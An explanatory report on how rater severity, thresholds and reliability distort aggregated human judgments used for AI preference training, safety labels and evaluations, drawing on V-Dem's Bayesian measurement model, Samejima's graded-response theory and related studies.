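# Rater thresholds and reliability in aggregating human judgments for AI oversight

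## Why the same rating can mean different things

When a teacher marks an essay or a crowd worker grades a chatbot's reply, the score depends partly on the text and partly on the person judging it. Rater modelling is a family of statistical methods that estimate both parts together. Researchers in educational testing have long studied this problem, and political scientists use the same tools to build datasets from expert opinion. AI developers collect many such judgments but usually combine them more simply, by taking the average or the most common answer.

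### Where human ratings enter AI oversight

Developers have no automatic test for much of what they want from a language model, the type of system behind chatbots. A program can check the answer to a sum, but deciding whether a story holds a reader's interest or whether advice could hurt someone takes judgment, and some of that judgment still comes from people. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the main training technique that uses such data, Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI-generated preferences behind the latest models is unknown.

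In that technique a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model to score responses as people would, then use its scores to train another model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large open collection of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part, with three to five on each comparison. A rater could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or reject both. The NVIDIA team kept the three ratings that were closest together, averaged them and rounded the result. It discarded comparisons on which those three were still far apart. Lambert describes early work that kept less detail, offering raters eight degrees of preference but reducing each answer to a choice of winner before training the reward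 model.

Developers use safety labels for a different purpose, to train and test classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Raters mark a prompt or conversation as safe or unsafe, or place it on a scale of harm. In *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), twelve raters labeled the data, with at least three on each case. They agreed about 74% of the time, and a majority vote decided whether a conversation counted as safe. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) started with a four-point scale from safe to harmful and collapsed it to two categories for training. When a scale is collapsed this way, the final label depends heavily on where each rater draws the line between the two categories.

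People also use human ratings to rank finished systems. Visitors to Arena, a public site where people vote between two systems' answers, had cast more than 82 million votes by mid-2026, according to the company's announcement *$100M in eight months*. Human ratings are also used to test AI judges, which are language models that rate or compare AI outputs in place of people. Software engineering researchers usually check how closely an AI judge matches the mean or median of several people's ratings, according to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026). That single figure can hide a lot of disagreement among the raters. In one set of 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to a change in code, six raters scored how well each message captured the change. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages. On nearly half, their scores spread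 across at least two points of a five-point scale.

### Latent values, thresholds, severity and reliability

Statistical models of raters assume that each case (a response, a conversation, a country in a given year) has a position on a continuous scale, say from harmless to extremely harmful. This position is called the case's latent value because nobody observes it directly. A rater forms an impression of the latent value and has to report that impression in one of a few categories. A threshold is the point on the scale at which a rater moves from one category to the next.

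Severity is a rater's overall strictness, which shifts all of that rater's thresholds together. On the quality scales that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) discuss in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, severe raters give lower scores. On a harm scale they give higher scores, because less harm is enough to cross each threshold. Two equally strict raters can still have different thresholds, as when one avoids both ends of the scale and the other mostly uses the ends. Reliability is how closely a rater's ratings follow the latent value, and a strict rater can be as reliable as a lenient one.

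Averaging takes the mean of a case's ratings, and majority vote takes the category that more than half of the raters chose. In their plain forms, both give every rater the same weight and treat "serious harm" as meaning the same thing whichever rater chooses it.

### Three reasons why raters disagree

Random error can lead the same rater to score the same case differently on different occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored one exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and the system offered its help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. That case is extreme, but inconsistency is common. In the same study, people who rated the harm of two prompts with equivalent meaning but different wording gave scores more than 15 points apart about 29% of the time. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey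 of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding that raters contradicted themselves in around a quarter of their answers across four language tasks. These errors tend to cancel out over a large panel, but often do not when there are only three raters.

Raters can also perceive the same thing but use the scale differently. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) asked four people with lived experience of disability to rate 175 prompts for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. One rater's median rating was 2 and another's was 4, but each rater's scores put twelve categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. These rankings average at least ten prompts per category, so the four may well have disagreed about the order of individual prompts. Still, most of the gap between the medians seems to come from how the raters used the scale. Psychometricians, who study measurement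 in psychology and education, call such systematic differences differential item functioning.

Differences in how raters use a scale are harder to isolate when the raters judge different material. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one contractor mostly rated one response "better", while those from a second contractor, who handled the prompts in languages other than English, tended to report only slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its raters to commit to firm preferences, and that the second group's prompts may have been easier, which would have made the responses closer in quality. Because the two groups worked on separate prompts, it is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

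Some raters disagree because they are looking for different things. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. These raters will rank responses differently, and adjusting their thresholds cannot reconcile the rankings. Asking each rater to judge the same case again does not reveal the problem, because each may give the same rating every time.

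Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for such patterns in a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each with safety labels from 123 raters. Some raters marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, though the experts who set the reference labels had called those replies safe. Others marked a reply unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge the reply alone. Oesterling and colleagues class this last pattern as a misunderstanding of the task, which clearer instructions could fix, rather than a disagreement rooted in values. The two are hard to distinguish with a statistical model, because a rater who consistently answers the wrong question can produce much the same pattern of ratings as one who consistently holds an unusual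 view.

### A small example

Suppose that raters judge three chatbot replies about prescription medicines, marking each as 1 (no harm), 2 (mild harm) or 3 (serious harm). The true harmfulness of the replies, on a hidden scale from 0 to 10, is 4, 6 and 8. Two raters, Ana and Ben, perceive it exactly, and both count anything below 2 as harmless. Ana draws the line between mild and serious at 5, and Ben draws it at 7. They agree on how harmful the middle reply is, but Ana marks it serious and Ben marks it mild because they define "serious" differently.

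A third rater, Cal, clicks through the task without reading, and happens to land on 3, 1 and 1.

| True harmfulness | Ana | Ben | Cal | Mean | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 | mild |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | none |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 | serious |

The mean gives the least and the most harmful replies the same score and puts the middle one below both, because it weights Ana's strictness, Ben's leniency and Cal's indifference equally. Majority vote works better on the least and most harmful replies, where Ana and Ben agree and outvote Cal. On the middle reply there is no majority, and Cal would have decided the label if he had happened to click 2 or 3.

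Someone who knew all three raters' habits could do better still. They would ignore Cal and take Ana's 3 and Ben's 2 together as evidence that the middle reply lies between 5 and 7. That range is narrower than the one the raters' agreement gives for either of the other replies, so the disagreement between Ana and Ben is useful. But nobody knows these habits in advance. From the middle reply alone, an observer cannot tell whether Ana is strict or noticed something that Ben missed. Telling these explanations apart takes many cases, including some that both have rated. The distinction matters most when raters divide up the work. If Ana rated all of one system's replies and Ben all of another's, Ana's system would look more dangerous even if the two systems were identical. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give the same warning about comparisons of quality.

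Raters like Cal also appear in real data. In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' datasets, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may be arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether the filtered labels would train a better reward model. But the result does suggest that unreliable raters' errors can lean in one direction, and adding more such raters would not average out that bias.

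### The V-Dem project

Political scientists have dealt with this problem on a large scale in Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem reports that the 2026 version of its dataset has scores for 179 countries for 2025, and its longest series go back to 1789. Research assistants can look up some of the facts it records, such as whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the government. Whether the legislature actually does so is a matter of judgment, and for such questions V-Dem relies on more than 4,200 country experts. Around five experts independently rate each country in each year.

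*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) uses the question on freedom from political killings as an example. A rating of 0 means that the state kills opponents systematically, typically with its leaders' approval, and 4 means that no such killings occur. To choose among the ratings in between, an expert must decide whether killings are frequent, occasional or confined to a few isolated cases. Governments hide the evidence, so experts make mistakes. Experts also read the categories differently. In the paper's phrase, Mary's "somewhat" may be Bob's "mostly". Pemstein and colleagues therefore consider plain averages inappropriate where there is strong evidence that experts use the scale differently. V-Dem instead fits a statistical model that estimates each expert's thresholds and reliability along with the latent value for each country and year, and publishes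 a margin of uncertainty with every estimate.

An AI developer who asks five people whether a reply is mildly or seriously harmful is in a similar position. The categories are ordered and defined in words, there is no answer key, and each rater sees only a small part of the material. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give a reason to expect larger distortions in AI work, where raters often come from crowdsourcing sites or temporary contracts and may have less training and motivation than the career raters who score large educational tests.

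The comparison with V-Dem has limits. A V-Dem expert typically rates one country over more than a century, though often in long blocks, which gives the model plenty of data on each expert. AI projects vary widely in how many ratings each person gives. The twelve raters behind AEGIS2.0 produced 86,736 ratings, an average of more than 7,000 each, whereas those behind HelpSteer3-Preference averaged roughly 20 to 30 each on the comparisons that NVIDIA kept, which is little data for estimating a person's rating habits. V-Dem also assumes that every country has one true level of freedom from political killings in a given year. He et al. doubt that subjective criteria, such as the conciseness of a summary, have a comparable true level.

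So it is an open question whether models that estimate each rater's thresholds and reliability produce better preference labels, safety labels and evaluations of AI systems than majority vote or averaging, and what data they need to do so.

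## How the V-Dem model represents a rater

V-Dem fits a separate model to each question in its survey. For the question on political killings, the model has one latent value for each case (a country at a particular time) and five numbers for each rater. Four are thresholds that divide the scale's five categories, and the fifth measures the rater's reliability. *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017) reports 1,048 raters on this question, so the model has to estimate more than 5,000 numbers for the raters alone.

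### From perception to rating

Let z be the latent value of a case, with higher values meaning more freedom from political killings. The rater's perception of the case is then:

perception = z + error

The errors average to zero over many cases, and their typical size, σ, differs from rater to rater. They stand for everything accidental in a judgment, such as a report the rater overlooked or a source that turned out to be wrong.

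The rater's thresholds are τ₁, τ₂ and so on, and the categories are numbered from the lowest up. The rater chooses category k if the perception is above τₖ₋₁ but not above τₖ. The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit, so a scale with five categories needs four thresholds.

These assumptions are enough to give the probability of each rating. The rater chooses category k when z + error falls between τₖ₋₁ and τₖ, which is the same as the error falling between τₖ₋₁ − z and τₖ − z. Dividing by σ expresses the error as a multiple of the rater's typical error. Let F(x) be the probability that an error measured this way is no larger than x. The chance of landing between two limits is the chance of being below the upper one minus the chance of being below the lower one:

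Pr(category k) = F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

V-Dem uses the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, for F.

Suppose a case has a latent value of 0.5 and the scale has four categories, labelled 0 to 3. Rater A has thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. Rater B has thresholds at 0, 1 and 2, so B is more severe, meaning that B gives lower ratings to the same case. For A to give a rating of 2, A's perception must fall between 0 and 1. If σ is 1, the probability of this is F(0.5) − F(−0.5), or 0.69 − 0.31, which is about 0.38. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

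| Rater | Rates 0 | Rates 1 | Rates 2 | Rates 3 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, σ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.93 |
| B, σ = 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| A, σ = 2 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.77 |

When σ is 1, A most often answers 2 and B most often answers 1, although they perceive the case equally well. Their average ratings differ by almost a whole category, and having both rate more cases like this one would not eliminate the difference.

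Doubling A's typical error cuts the probability of a 2 to about 0.20. The most likely answer is now 3, even though the case sits exactly in the middle of A's category 2. This happens because the end categories are open-ended, so large errors all land in them. It is therefore hard to tell from one person's ratings alone whether they are erratic or prefer the ends of the scale.

The model gives each rater only one σ and one set of thresholds per question. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that a rater may apply different standards to different countries, and that the model largely assumes there are no systematic biases that thresholds cannot capture. The equivalent in AI work would be a rater who is strict about medical advice and lenient about insults. If both count as "harm" on one scale, the model would treat some of that pattern as random error.

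### The item response form

Psychometricians usually write the same model in a slightly different way. They define β as 1/σ and γₖ as τₖ/σ, which turns the formula into:

Pr(category k) = F(γₖ − βz) − F(γₖ₋₁ − βz)

The probabilities are identical. The parameter β, the rater's discrimination, determines how strongly the ratings respond to the latent value z. When β is close to zero, z has almost no effect and the ratings are close to pure noise. The γ parameters mix a rater's thresholds with the rater's reliability, which makes them easy to misread. When A's σ rises from 1 to 2, β falls to 0.5 and the γ values shrink from −1, 0 and 1 to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, though A's thresholds on the latent scale stay the same. Comparing two raters' thresholds therefore requires dividing each rater's γ values by that rater's β.

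This form comes from educational testing. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, wanted to give students partial credit on hard reasoning problems instead of marking each answer right or wrong. The latent value was a student's ability, and each test question had its own thresholds and discrimination. Samejima also calculated the probability of each grade by subtracting one cumulative curve from another. In V-Dem's version, countries replace students and raters replace test questions. A severe rater is like a difficult question, and an unreliable rater is like a badly written question that good and weak students are almost equally likely to get right.

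Samejima treated the properties of the questions as known, whereas V-Dem has to estimate the properties of its raters together with the latent values. For the multi-rater version, Pemstein and colleagues cite *Ordinal Data Modeling*, a 1999 textbook by Valen Johnson and James Albert. Political scientists had used similar methods before V-Dem. *Expert Opinion, Agency Characteristics, and Agency Preferences* (Clinton and Lewis, 2008) combined expert ratings with objective data to estimate the policy preferences of 82 US government agencies. *Democratic Compromise* (Pemstein, Meserve and Melton, 2010) combined ten existing democracy scales and estimated how reliable each was, much as one would for human raters.

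Marquardt and Pemstein also tested simpler models that give each rater a single severity parameter instead of separate thresholds. They object that two raters may agree on what counts as systematic killing but disagree about where "occasional" ends and "frequent" begins, and a single parameter that shifts all of a rater's thresholds together cannot represent that. Separate thresholds require enough data to estimate several numbers per rater instead of one or two.

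### How the model combines ratings

V-Dem's model is Bayesian. It starts with a rough distribution for each latent value and updates it using the ratings. The resulting posterior distribution describes how plausible each possible latent value is given the ratings.

The updating is easiest to follow if one pretends that the raters' perceptions are visible. Suppose the starting distribution for z is normal with mean m and variance 1. (V-Dem bases m on the raters' own average.) Then the posterior mean is a weighted average:

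posterior mean = (m + Σ β² × perception) / (1 + Σ β²)

The sums run over everyone who rated the case, and the posterior variance is 1/(1 + Σ β²). A rater with a σ of 1 has a weight of 1, the same as the starting distribution. The weight is 4 when σ is 0.5 and a quarter when σ is 2.

The formula in Pemstein and colleagues' working paper has β where this report has β². The square follows from the paper's definitions, because the correct weight for a perception with normal errors is 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of those errors. The discrepancy should not affect V-Dem's published estimates, because the estimation code printed in the paper uses the category probabilities directly instead of this formula.

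In practice the perceptions are hidden, and a rating shows only which two thresholds the perception fell between. If A answers 2 or B answers 1, that rater's perception was between 0 and 1. If σ is 1 for both raters, the two ratings are therefore the same evidence about the case. Starting from a mean of 0, they together give a posterior mean of about 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.59. If both raters had answered 2, B's perception would have been between 1 and 2, and the posterior mean would have been about 0.65. So in this example, the raters' perceptions are closer together when their ratings differ than when they match. Pemstein and colleagues similarly note that five V-Dem raters who all choose "mostly respected" may still disagree about how well a government respects the right in question.

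The weight of a rating also depends on where the case lies on the latent scale. Samejima measured this with information, which is large when a small change in the latent value would noticeably change the probabilities of the different answers. It is the sum, over all categories, of the squared slope of the category's probability curve divided by its probability. In the table below, a value of 1 is the information gained from seeing the exact perception of a rater with σ of 1.

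| Rater | Case at 0.5 | Case at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, σ = 1 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| B, σ = 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| A, σ = 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The case at 0.5 is close to thresholds of both raters, so four categories preserve most of the information in their perceptions. Doubling A's typical error reduces that information to about a quarter. The case at 3 is well above A's highest threshold. A gives it the top rating about 98% of the time and would give a case at 4 the same rating even more often, so A's rating does little to distinguish the two. B's highest threshold is at 2, and B's ratings of the case at 3 are more than three times as informative as A's. Better perception does not help A much with this case, because A has no threshold near it. This is an argument for having both severe and lenient raters on a panel, provided that someone estimates their thresholds.

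Samejima proved that splitting a category in two never reduces the information in a rating. Merging categories usually does. If A's four categories became two, divided at the threshold of 0, the information about the case at 0.5 would fall from 0.86 to 0.58, and the information about the case at 3 would fall from 0.13 to about 0.01. Safety datasets that collapse a graded harm scale into "safe" and "unsafe" lose information in this way, though how much depends on where the cases and thresholds lie.

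However, extra categories do not always add much information. Samejima compared questions from a reasoning test taken by 883 junior high school students near Tokyo. One question had four grades, but its three thresholds were close together, between −0.15 and 0.19. Another had three grades, with thresholds at 0.21 and 1.02. Grading answers in steps, rather than as right or wrong, added more information for the second question, even though it had fewer grades.

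### Where the reliability estimates come from

V-Dem has no answer key for measuring σ directly, so it infers each rater's reliability from how well their ratings fit with everyone else's.

Marquardt and Pemstein distinguish agreement, which is how far raters give the same score to a case, from reliability, which is how consistent a rater is relative to other raters across many cases. Someone who always scores one category below the rest of the panel, but whose scores rise and fall with theirs, disagrees constantly and can still be highly reliable. The model can explain that pattern with higher thresholds, but thresholds can't explain a rater whose scores rise when everyone else's fall. Whatever their thresholds, a rater who perceived every case accurately would never give a lower rating to a case with a higher latent value. If the other ratings strongly suggest that one case is higher than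 another, a rater who ranks them the other way has probably made an error, and many such reversals lower the estimate of that rater's β.

Estimates of the latent values depend on estimates of the raters' thresholds and reliabilities, and vice versa, so the model estimates them all at once. It searches for combinations that make the observed ratings probable. This works only if raters judge several cases and their cases overlap. If each case had only one rater, there would be no other ratings to compare that rater's pattern with.

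Marquardt and Pemstein found a clear example of differing reliability in the ratings for Russia. One rater scored the Stalin era as the period with the most freedom from political killings, while the others considered the killings of the Stalinist terror more systematic than those under the tsars or in the late Communist period. Models that estimated reliability gave this rater less influence, and their estimates for Russia were considerably less uncertain. An example from Canada is less clear. One rater reported occasional political killings until the 1960s, while all the others reported none at any point since 1900. Marquardt and Pemstein treat this as evidence that reliability varies. That is a reasonable guess, but the lone rater could also have known about events that the others missed, and there is no way to tell from the ratings alone.

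The approach therefore depends on the assumption, stated by Marquardt and Pemstein, that the average rater is unbiased after allowing for differences in how raters use the scale. If most raters share a mistake, the model will count their agreement as a sign of reliability and give less weight to the raters who were right. For example, if most of a safety panel mistakenly judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, the model could well treat the people who followed the instructions as the unreliable ones.

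The model also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the latent value is fixed, so V-Dem's code multiplies the probabilities of their ratings together. Samejima makes the same assumption about a student's answers to different questions. If two raters relied on the same misleading newspaper report, their errors would not be independent. The model would still count the shared error as two separate pieces of evidence, and would therefore understate the uncertainty in its estimate.

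### The prior on discrimination

V-Dem's prior, or starting distribution, for each rater's discrimination is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, cut off at zero. This prior is fairly permissive, with about 90% of it between 0.16 and 2.7, which corresponds to typical errors between roughly 6 and 0.4 on the latent scale. The estimate for a rater with very few ratings stays close to the prior, so new raters all have much the same weight until they have enough ratings to show whether they are unusually good or bad.

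The cut-off at zero rules out raters who use the scale backwards. Without some such restriction, the scale's direction would be undetermined, because reversing the sign of every latent value and every discrimination parameter would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Pemstein and colleagues justify the restriction by saying that V-Dem's raters know enough to use the scale in the right direction.

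The restriction is less safe for crowd workers. A worker who misreads the instructions and thinks that 1 means the most harmful will give ratings that are wrong but highly informative, since they could be reversed. The V-Dem model gives such a worker a discrimination close to zero, so the ratings have little effect on its estimates. This is much better than averaging them in, but it throws away usable data, so developers would benefit from checking for reversed raters before fitting the model.

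### Uncertainty intervals

No simple formula gives the full posterior distribution, so V-Dem approximates it by simulation. The simulation draws many sets of values, each containing a latent value for every case and the thresholds and discrimination for every rater. More plausible sets are drawn more often. V-Dem runs the simulation four times for each question, normally for 10,000 steps each. It discards the first 1,000 steps of each run and saves every twentieth step after that, which leaves 450 draws per run and 1,800 in total.

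The published estimate for a case is the median of its 1,800 draws, and V-Dem also reports the narrowest range that contains 68% of them. Because the thresholds and reliabilities also vary from draw to draw, the range reflects uncertainty about the raters as well as about the case. It tends to be wide when a case has few raters or when they disagree in ways that their thresholds do not explain. Most of V-Dem's estimates for years before 1900 rely on a single rater, which makes the estimates for those years much less certain than later ones.

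The probability that a country improved between two years can also be estimated from the draws, as the share in which the later value is higher. Pemstein and colleagues recommend this method over checking whether two published ranges overlap, which they consider only a rule of thumb. If the same model were used to aggregate ratings of two AI systems, this method would give a probability that one is better instead of just two averages.

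Fitting this model takes much more computing than averaging the ratings. If more than 5% of the latent values fail a test of whether the four runs agree, V-Dem starts again with a longer simulation, in rare cases up to 200,000 steps. A single question takes from a couple of hours to several days, and V-Dem has more than 200 questions.

### Why V-Dem merges unchanged ratings

The intervals are trustworthy only if the model's assumptions about the amount of evidence are realistic. A rater who gives Sweden the top score for every year from 1950 to 2000 has entered 51 ratings but probably made fewer than 51 separate judgments. V-Dem's online form lets raters drag one score across many years. If the rater was wrong about the period, the same error appears in every year.

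Treating these as 51 separate ratings would make the model overestimate the raters' reliability. Several northern European countries have constant, high scores from all their raters throughout the postwar period. Counting each year separately would treat those scores as dozens of occasions on which the raters independently agreed, and the model would give the estimates unjustifiably narrow intervals.

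V-Dem therefore merges any stretch of time in which no rater for the country changes a score. If five raters all give a country a 4 from 1950 to 2000, the whole period becomes one observation. If one of them switches to a 3 in 1970, the period is split into two observations at that year. Pemstein and colleagues think this probably goes too far, since some raters may well have considered each decade separately, but they prefer intervals that are too wide to ones that are too narrow. The rule also fills in some missing data, because a rater who covered only part of a merged stretch counts as having rated all of it. It does not correct errors that persist from one stretch to the next, as when a rater consistently misjudges a government through several changes in its behaviour.

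V-Dem also experimented with models that tie each year's latent value to the previous year's. For Germany, the high scores of the postwar decades pulled up the estimates for the years of the Holocaust, although every rater had put those years in the lowest category. These models would not have solved the problem of repeated ratings either. A rater's errors in neighbouring years are not independent, and the models describe only how slowly countries change.

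AI datasets can contain the same kind of repetition. One person may make a single decision and apply it to twenty turns of a conversation, or to dozens of prompts generated from one template. V-Dem's rule can't be applied directly, because two unrelated replies can receive the same scores by coincidence. But a developer could group ratings by conversation or template and avoid counting each group as many independent judgments.

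Merging also reduces how much data V-Dem seems to have on each rater. In the 2017 data on political killings, the average rater had scored 83 country-years, which merging reduced to 15 observations. (The rule at that time also started a new observation whenever a rater reported a change in confidence, so the current rule would merge the same ratings at least as much.) The model estimates five numbers per rater, so it has about three observations for each number. The raters behind HelpSteer3-Preference made roughly 20 to 30 comparisons each, so they are not obviously worse off by this measure. Fifteen observations are too few on their own to estimate a person's thresholds precisely, particularly for a rater whose country never comes near the lower half of the scale.

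## Comparing raters who judged different cases

Most V-Dem raters score only one country, so comparing two countries also means comparing two groups of raters. AI labelling projects have the same problem when they divide cases among raters to save time and money.

### When severity cancels out

Suppose two raters score two chatbot replies, X and Y, for quality. The strict rater always gives one point less than the lenient one.

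| Reply | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

In a complete design like this one, every rater rates every case, so the strict rater lowers both means by half a point and X stays one point ahead. In a sparse design, each rater sees only some of the cases. If only the strict rater sees X and only the lenient rater sees Y, both replies score 3 and they tie. If the raters swap, X wins 4 to 2. The measured gap is zero or two points depending on who rated which reply, although both raters would put it at one.

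When every rater judges every case, the expected average ratings keep the cases in the right order even if raters differ in more complicated ways. In V-Dem's model, each rater's expected rating rises with the latent value wherever the thresholds are, so the panel's expected average rises too. Random errors can still put two cases in the wrong order, and uneven thresholds can distort the distances between them. Severity also matters when a score has to reach a fixed minimum, such as the average required to release a system. When raters choose between two responses instead of scoring them, each rater's severity affects both responses and largely cancels out.

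Kates, Paulsen and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Grade Gap*, studied the effect of having several graders in a university politics class of 135 students. Three teaching assistants each graded every midterm exam after training on a shared rubric. The researchers compared each student's rank under a single grader with their rank under the average of all three, and found an average difference of 22.5 places. Some of this must be random disagreement, but much of it came from one grader who was stricter than the others while ranking the students in much the same order.

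The same thing can distort a record of how an AI system changes over time. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews. One reviewer scored all the recordings until 21 May 2026, when a second reviewer, who was stricter by 0.79 standard deviations, took over roughly half of each batch. The raw scores flattened, as if the agent had stopped improving, but scores adjusted for the reviewers rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. Having such a strict reviewer score half of a batch lowers its average by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is enough to hide most of the improvement.

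### Why some overlap is necessary

Without some link between raters, a rater's severity is not identified, meaning that no amount of data of the same kind would determine it. In V-Dem's model, the probability of a rating depends only on the gaps between the rater's thresholds and the latent value of the case. Suppose a rater shares no cases with other raters. Adding 1 to all of that rater's thresholds and to the latent values of all their cases leaves every gap unchanged, so the ratings are exactly as probable as before. A strict rater with good cases can therefore produce the same ratings as a lenient rater with bad ones.

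A case that both raters judged resolves the ambiguity, because its latent value has to fit both raters' ratings. Shared cases can also link raters in a chain. If the first rater shares cases with the second, and the second with a third, the model can compare the first with the third, though each link adds some error. The data are connected when such a chain links every pair of raters.

Large datasets are not always connected, and small parts of them often aren't. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* describes 142,030 marks from a British clinical exam for doctors. All the examiners were connected in the full data and in each of three subsets that combined three sittings of the exam. One pair of sittings was also connected, but another split into 19 separate groups, and the model could not compare examiners in different groups. An AI developer who splits a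 connected dataset by month or by type of harm could disconnect it in the same way.

Raters do not always have to judge the same cases. Zhang and Esposito's method requires only that the two reviewers score recordings from the same batch, and that nobody assigns the recordings by difficulty. Each reviewer's share then reflects the same average quality, and the difference between their average scores measures the difference in severity. The first reviewer's scores, which span the whole period, link the batches. If that reviewer had left on the day the second one joined, nobody could have told a change in the agent from the change of reviewer. The method also assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant. If the first reviewer had become stricter over the summer, the agent would have seemed to get worse.

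Even when raters are connected by shared cases, the ratings may not be enough to estimate every other quantity in a model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed ratings by 15 people of news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI systems. Many summaries had only one rater, but the raters overlapped enough for the researchers to estimate severity. They could not estimate the model when they added a separate effect for each source, probably because each summary came from only one source. Adding a point to a source's effect and subtracting one from the effects of all its summaries would leave the predicted ratings unchanged. They instead fitted a separate model for each source, so comparisons between sources depend partly on each model's zero point.

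### Bridge and lateral coders

V-Dem can't assign countries at random, because few people know more than a handful of countries well enough to rate them. It has instead encouraged some raters, called bridge coders, to rate a second country, answering the same questions for the same period as for their first. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of bridge coders as 600 in one place and 700 in another, or roughly one in eight of the people who have rated for the project.

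At first, V-Dem encouraged raters to choose a second country with a very different history from the first. Someone who rates only stable democracies reveals little about their lower thresholds, and also rating a country that has been a dictatorship reveals more. V-Dem now asks raters to choose countries with few bridge coders, which does more to connect those countries' raters to everyone else. Pemstein, Tzelgov and Wang (2015), in *Evaluating and Improving Item Response Theory Models for Cross-National Expert Surveys*, also developed search algorithms for choosing the most useful bridges.

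Another group of about 350 raters, the lateral coders, each scored several countries for a short period, usually a single date in 2012. They covered 5.5 countries each on average, and some as many as 14. Lateral coders sometimes saw a country quite differently from its regular raters, which caused an unexpected problem, a jump in the country's estimate for the one year they had scored.

V-Dem now makes a copy of each such case. The copy includes everyone's ratings and helps the model estimate thresholds, while the published estimate uses only the ratings of regular raters, who scored the country for several years. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that this counts the regular raters' scores for that year twice, and that including the lateral coders would, in principle, make the estimate for that year more accurate. V-Dem leaves them out of the published estimate to keep the series consistent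 over time.

Both methods assume that raters apply the same thresholds to other countries as to their own, which may not be true. Coppedge and colleagues tested whether raters' personal characteristics predict their scores, and the only consistent pattern was that people rate their own country more harshly than foreigners do. They may know more about what goes wrong there. But if they hold their own country to a higher standard, a bridge coder will be more lenient about the second country than its own raters are. The model would then estimate that those raters are unusually strict and place their country too high.

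### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are short invented cases that any rater can judge. Survey researchers use them to compare people's answers to questions about their own health or life satisfaction, where nobody else can rate the same case. In *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, King and Wand (2006) developed methods for choosing good vignettes and analysing the answers.

V-Dem has included vignettes in its survey rounds since 2016. Each describes an imaginary country, without names or dates. The writers aim for cases on the boundary between two categories, because those reveal the most about a rater's thresholds. In the first round, 599 raters from 94 countries received vignettes for 31 questions. A year later, 1,400 raters from 174 countries received them for 66 questions, and later rounds have covered nearly all the questions that country experts answer. Raters can decline,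 but often close to 80% of returning raters have agreed to take part. Those who agree usually get vignettes for only about a fifth of the questions they have answered.

The model treats a vignette much like any other case, except that far more people have rated it. Everyone also reads the same description, so a rater cannot score it lower because they know about a massacre unknown to the others.

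The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that raters use the categories the same way for vignettes as for real cases. A rater might violate it by applying the written definitions carefully to an invented country but judging a real one by general impression. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all raters understand a vignette as describing the same level of whatever they are rating. It fails if, say, raters in one country take "the police detained several journalists" to imply torture and raters elsewhere do not. *Slipping anchor?* proposes formal tests of both.

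V-Dem checks whether raters put the vignettes for a question in the same order. Frequent reversals, which thresholds alone cannot produce, suggest that the descriptions are unclear or that raters understand them differently. In its 2018 update, V-Dem replaced roughly the worst-performing 20% of its vignettes. But if all the raters in one country read every vignette as slightly worse than other people do, they will still put the vignettes in the usual order. The check will miss the difference, and the model will wrongly estimate that these raters have strict thresholds.

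### What the priors do when overlap is thin

Even with all these links, V-Dem's data do not fully determine how raters in different countries compare. The model fills the gaps with prior distributions for the thresholds and the latent values. For each threshold γ, the prior has three levels:

rater's threshold ~ Normal(country average, 0.2)

country average ~ Normal(world average, 0.2)

world average ~ Normal(0, 6)

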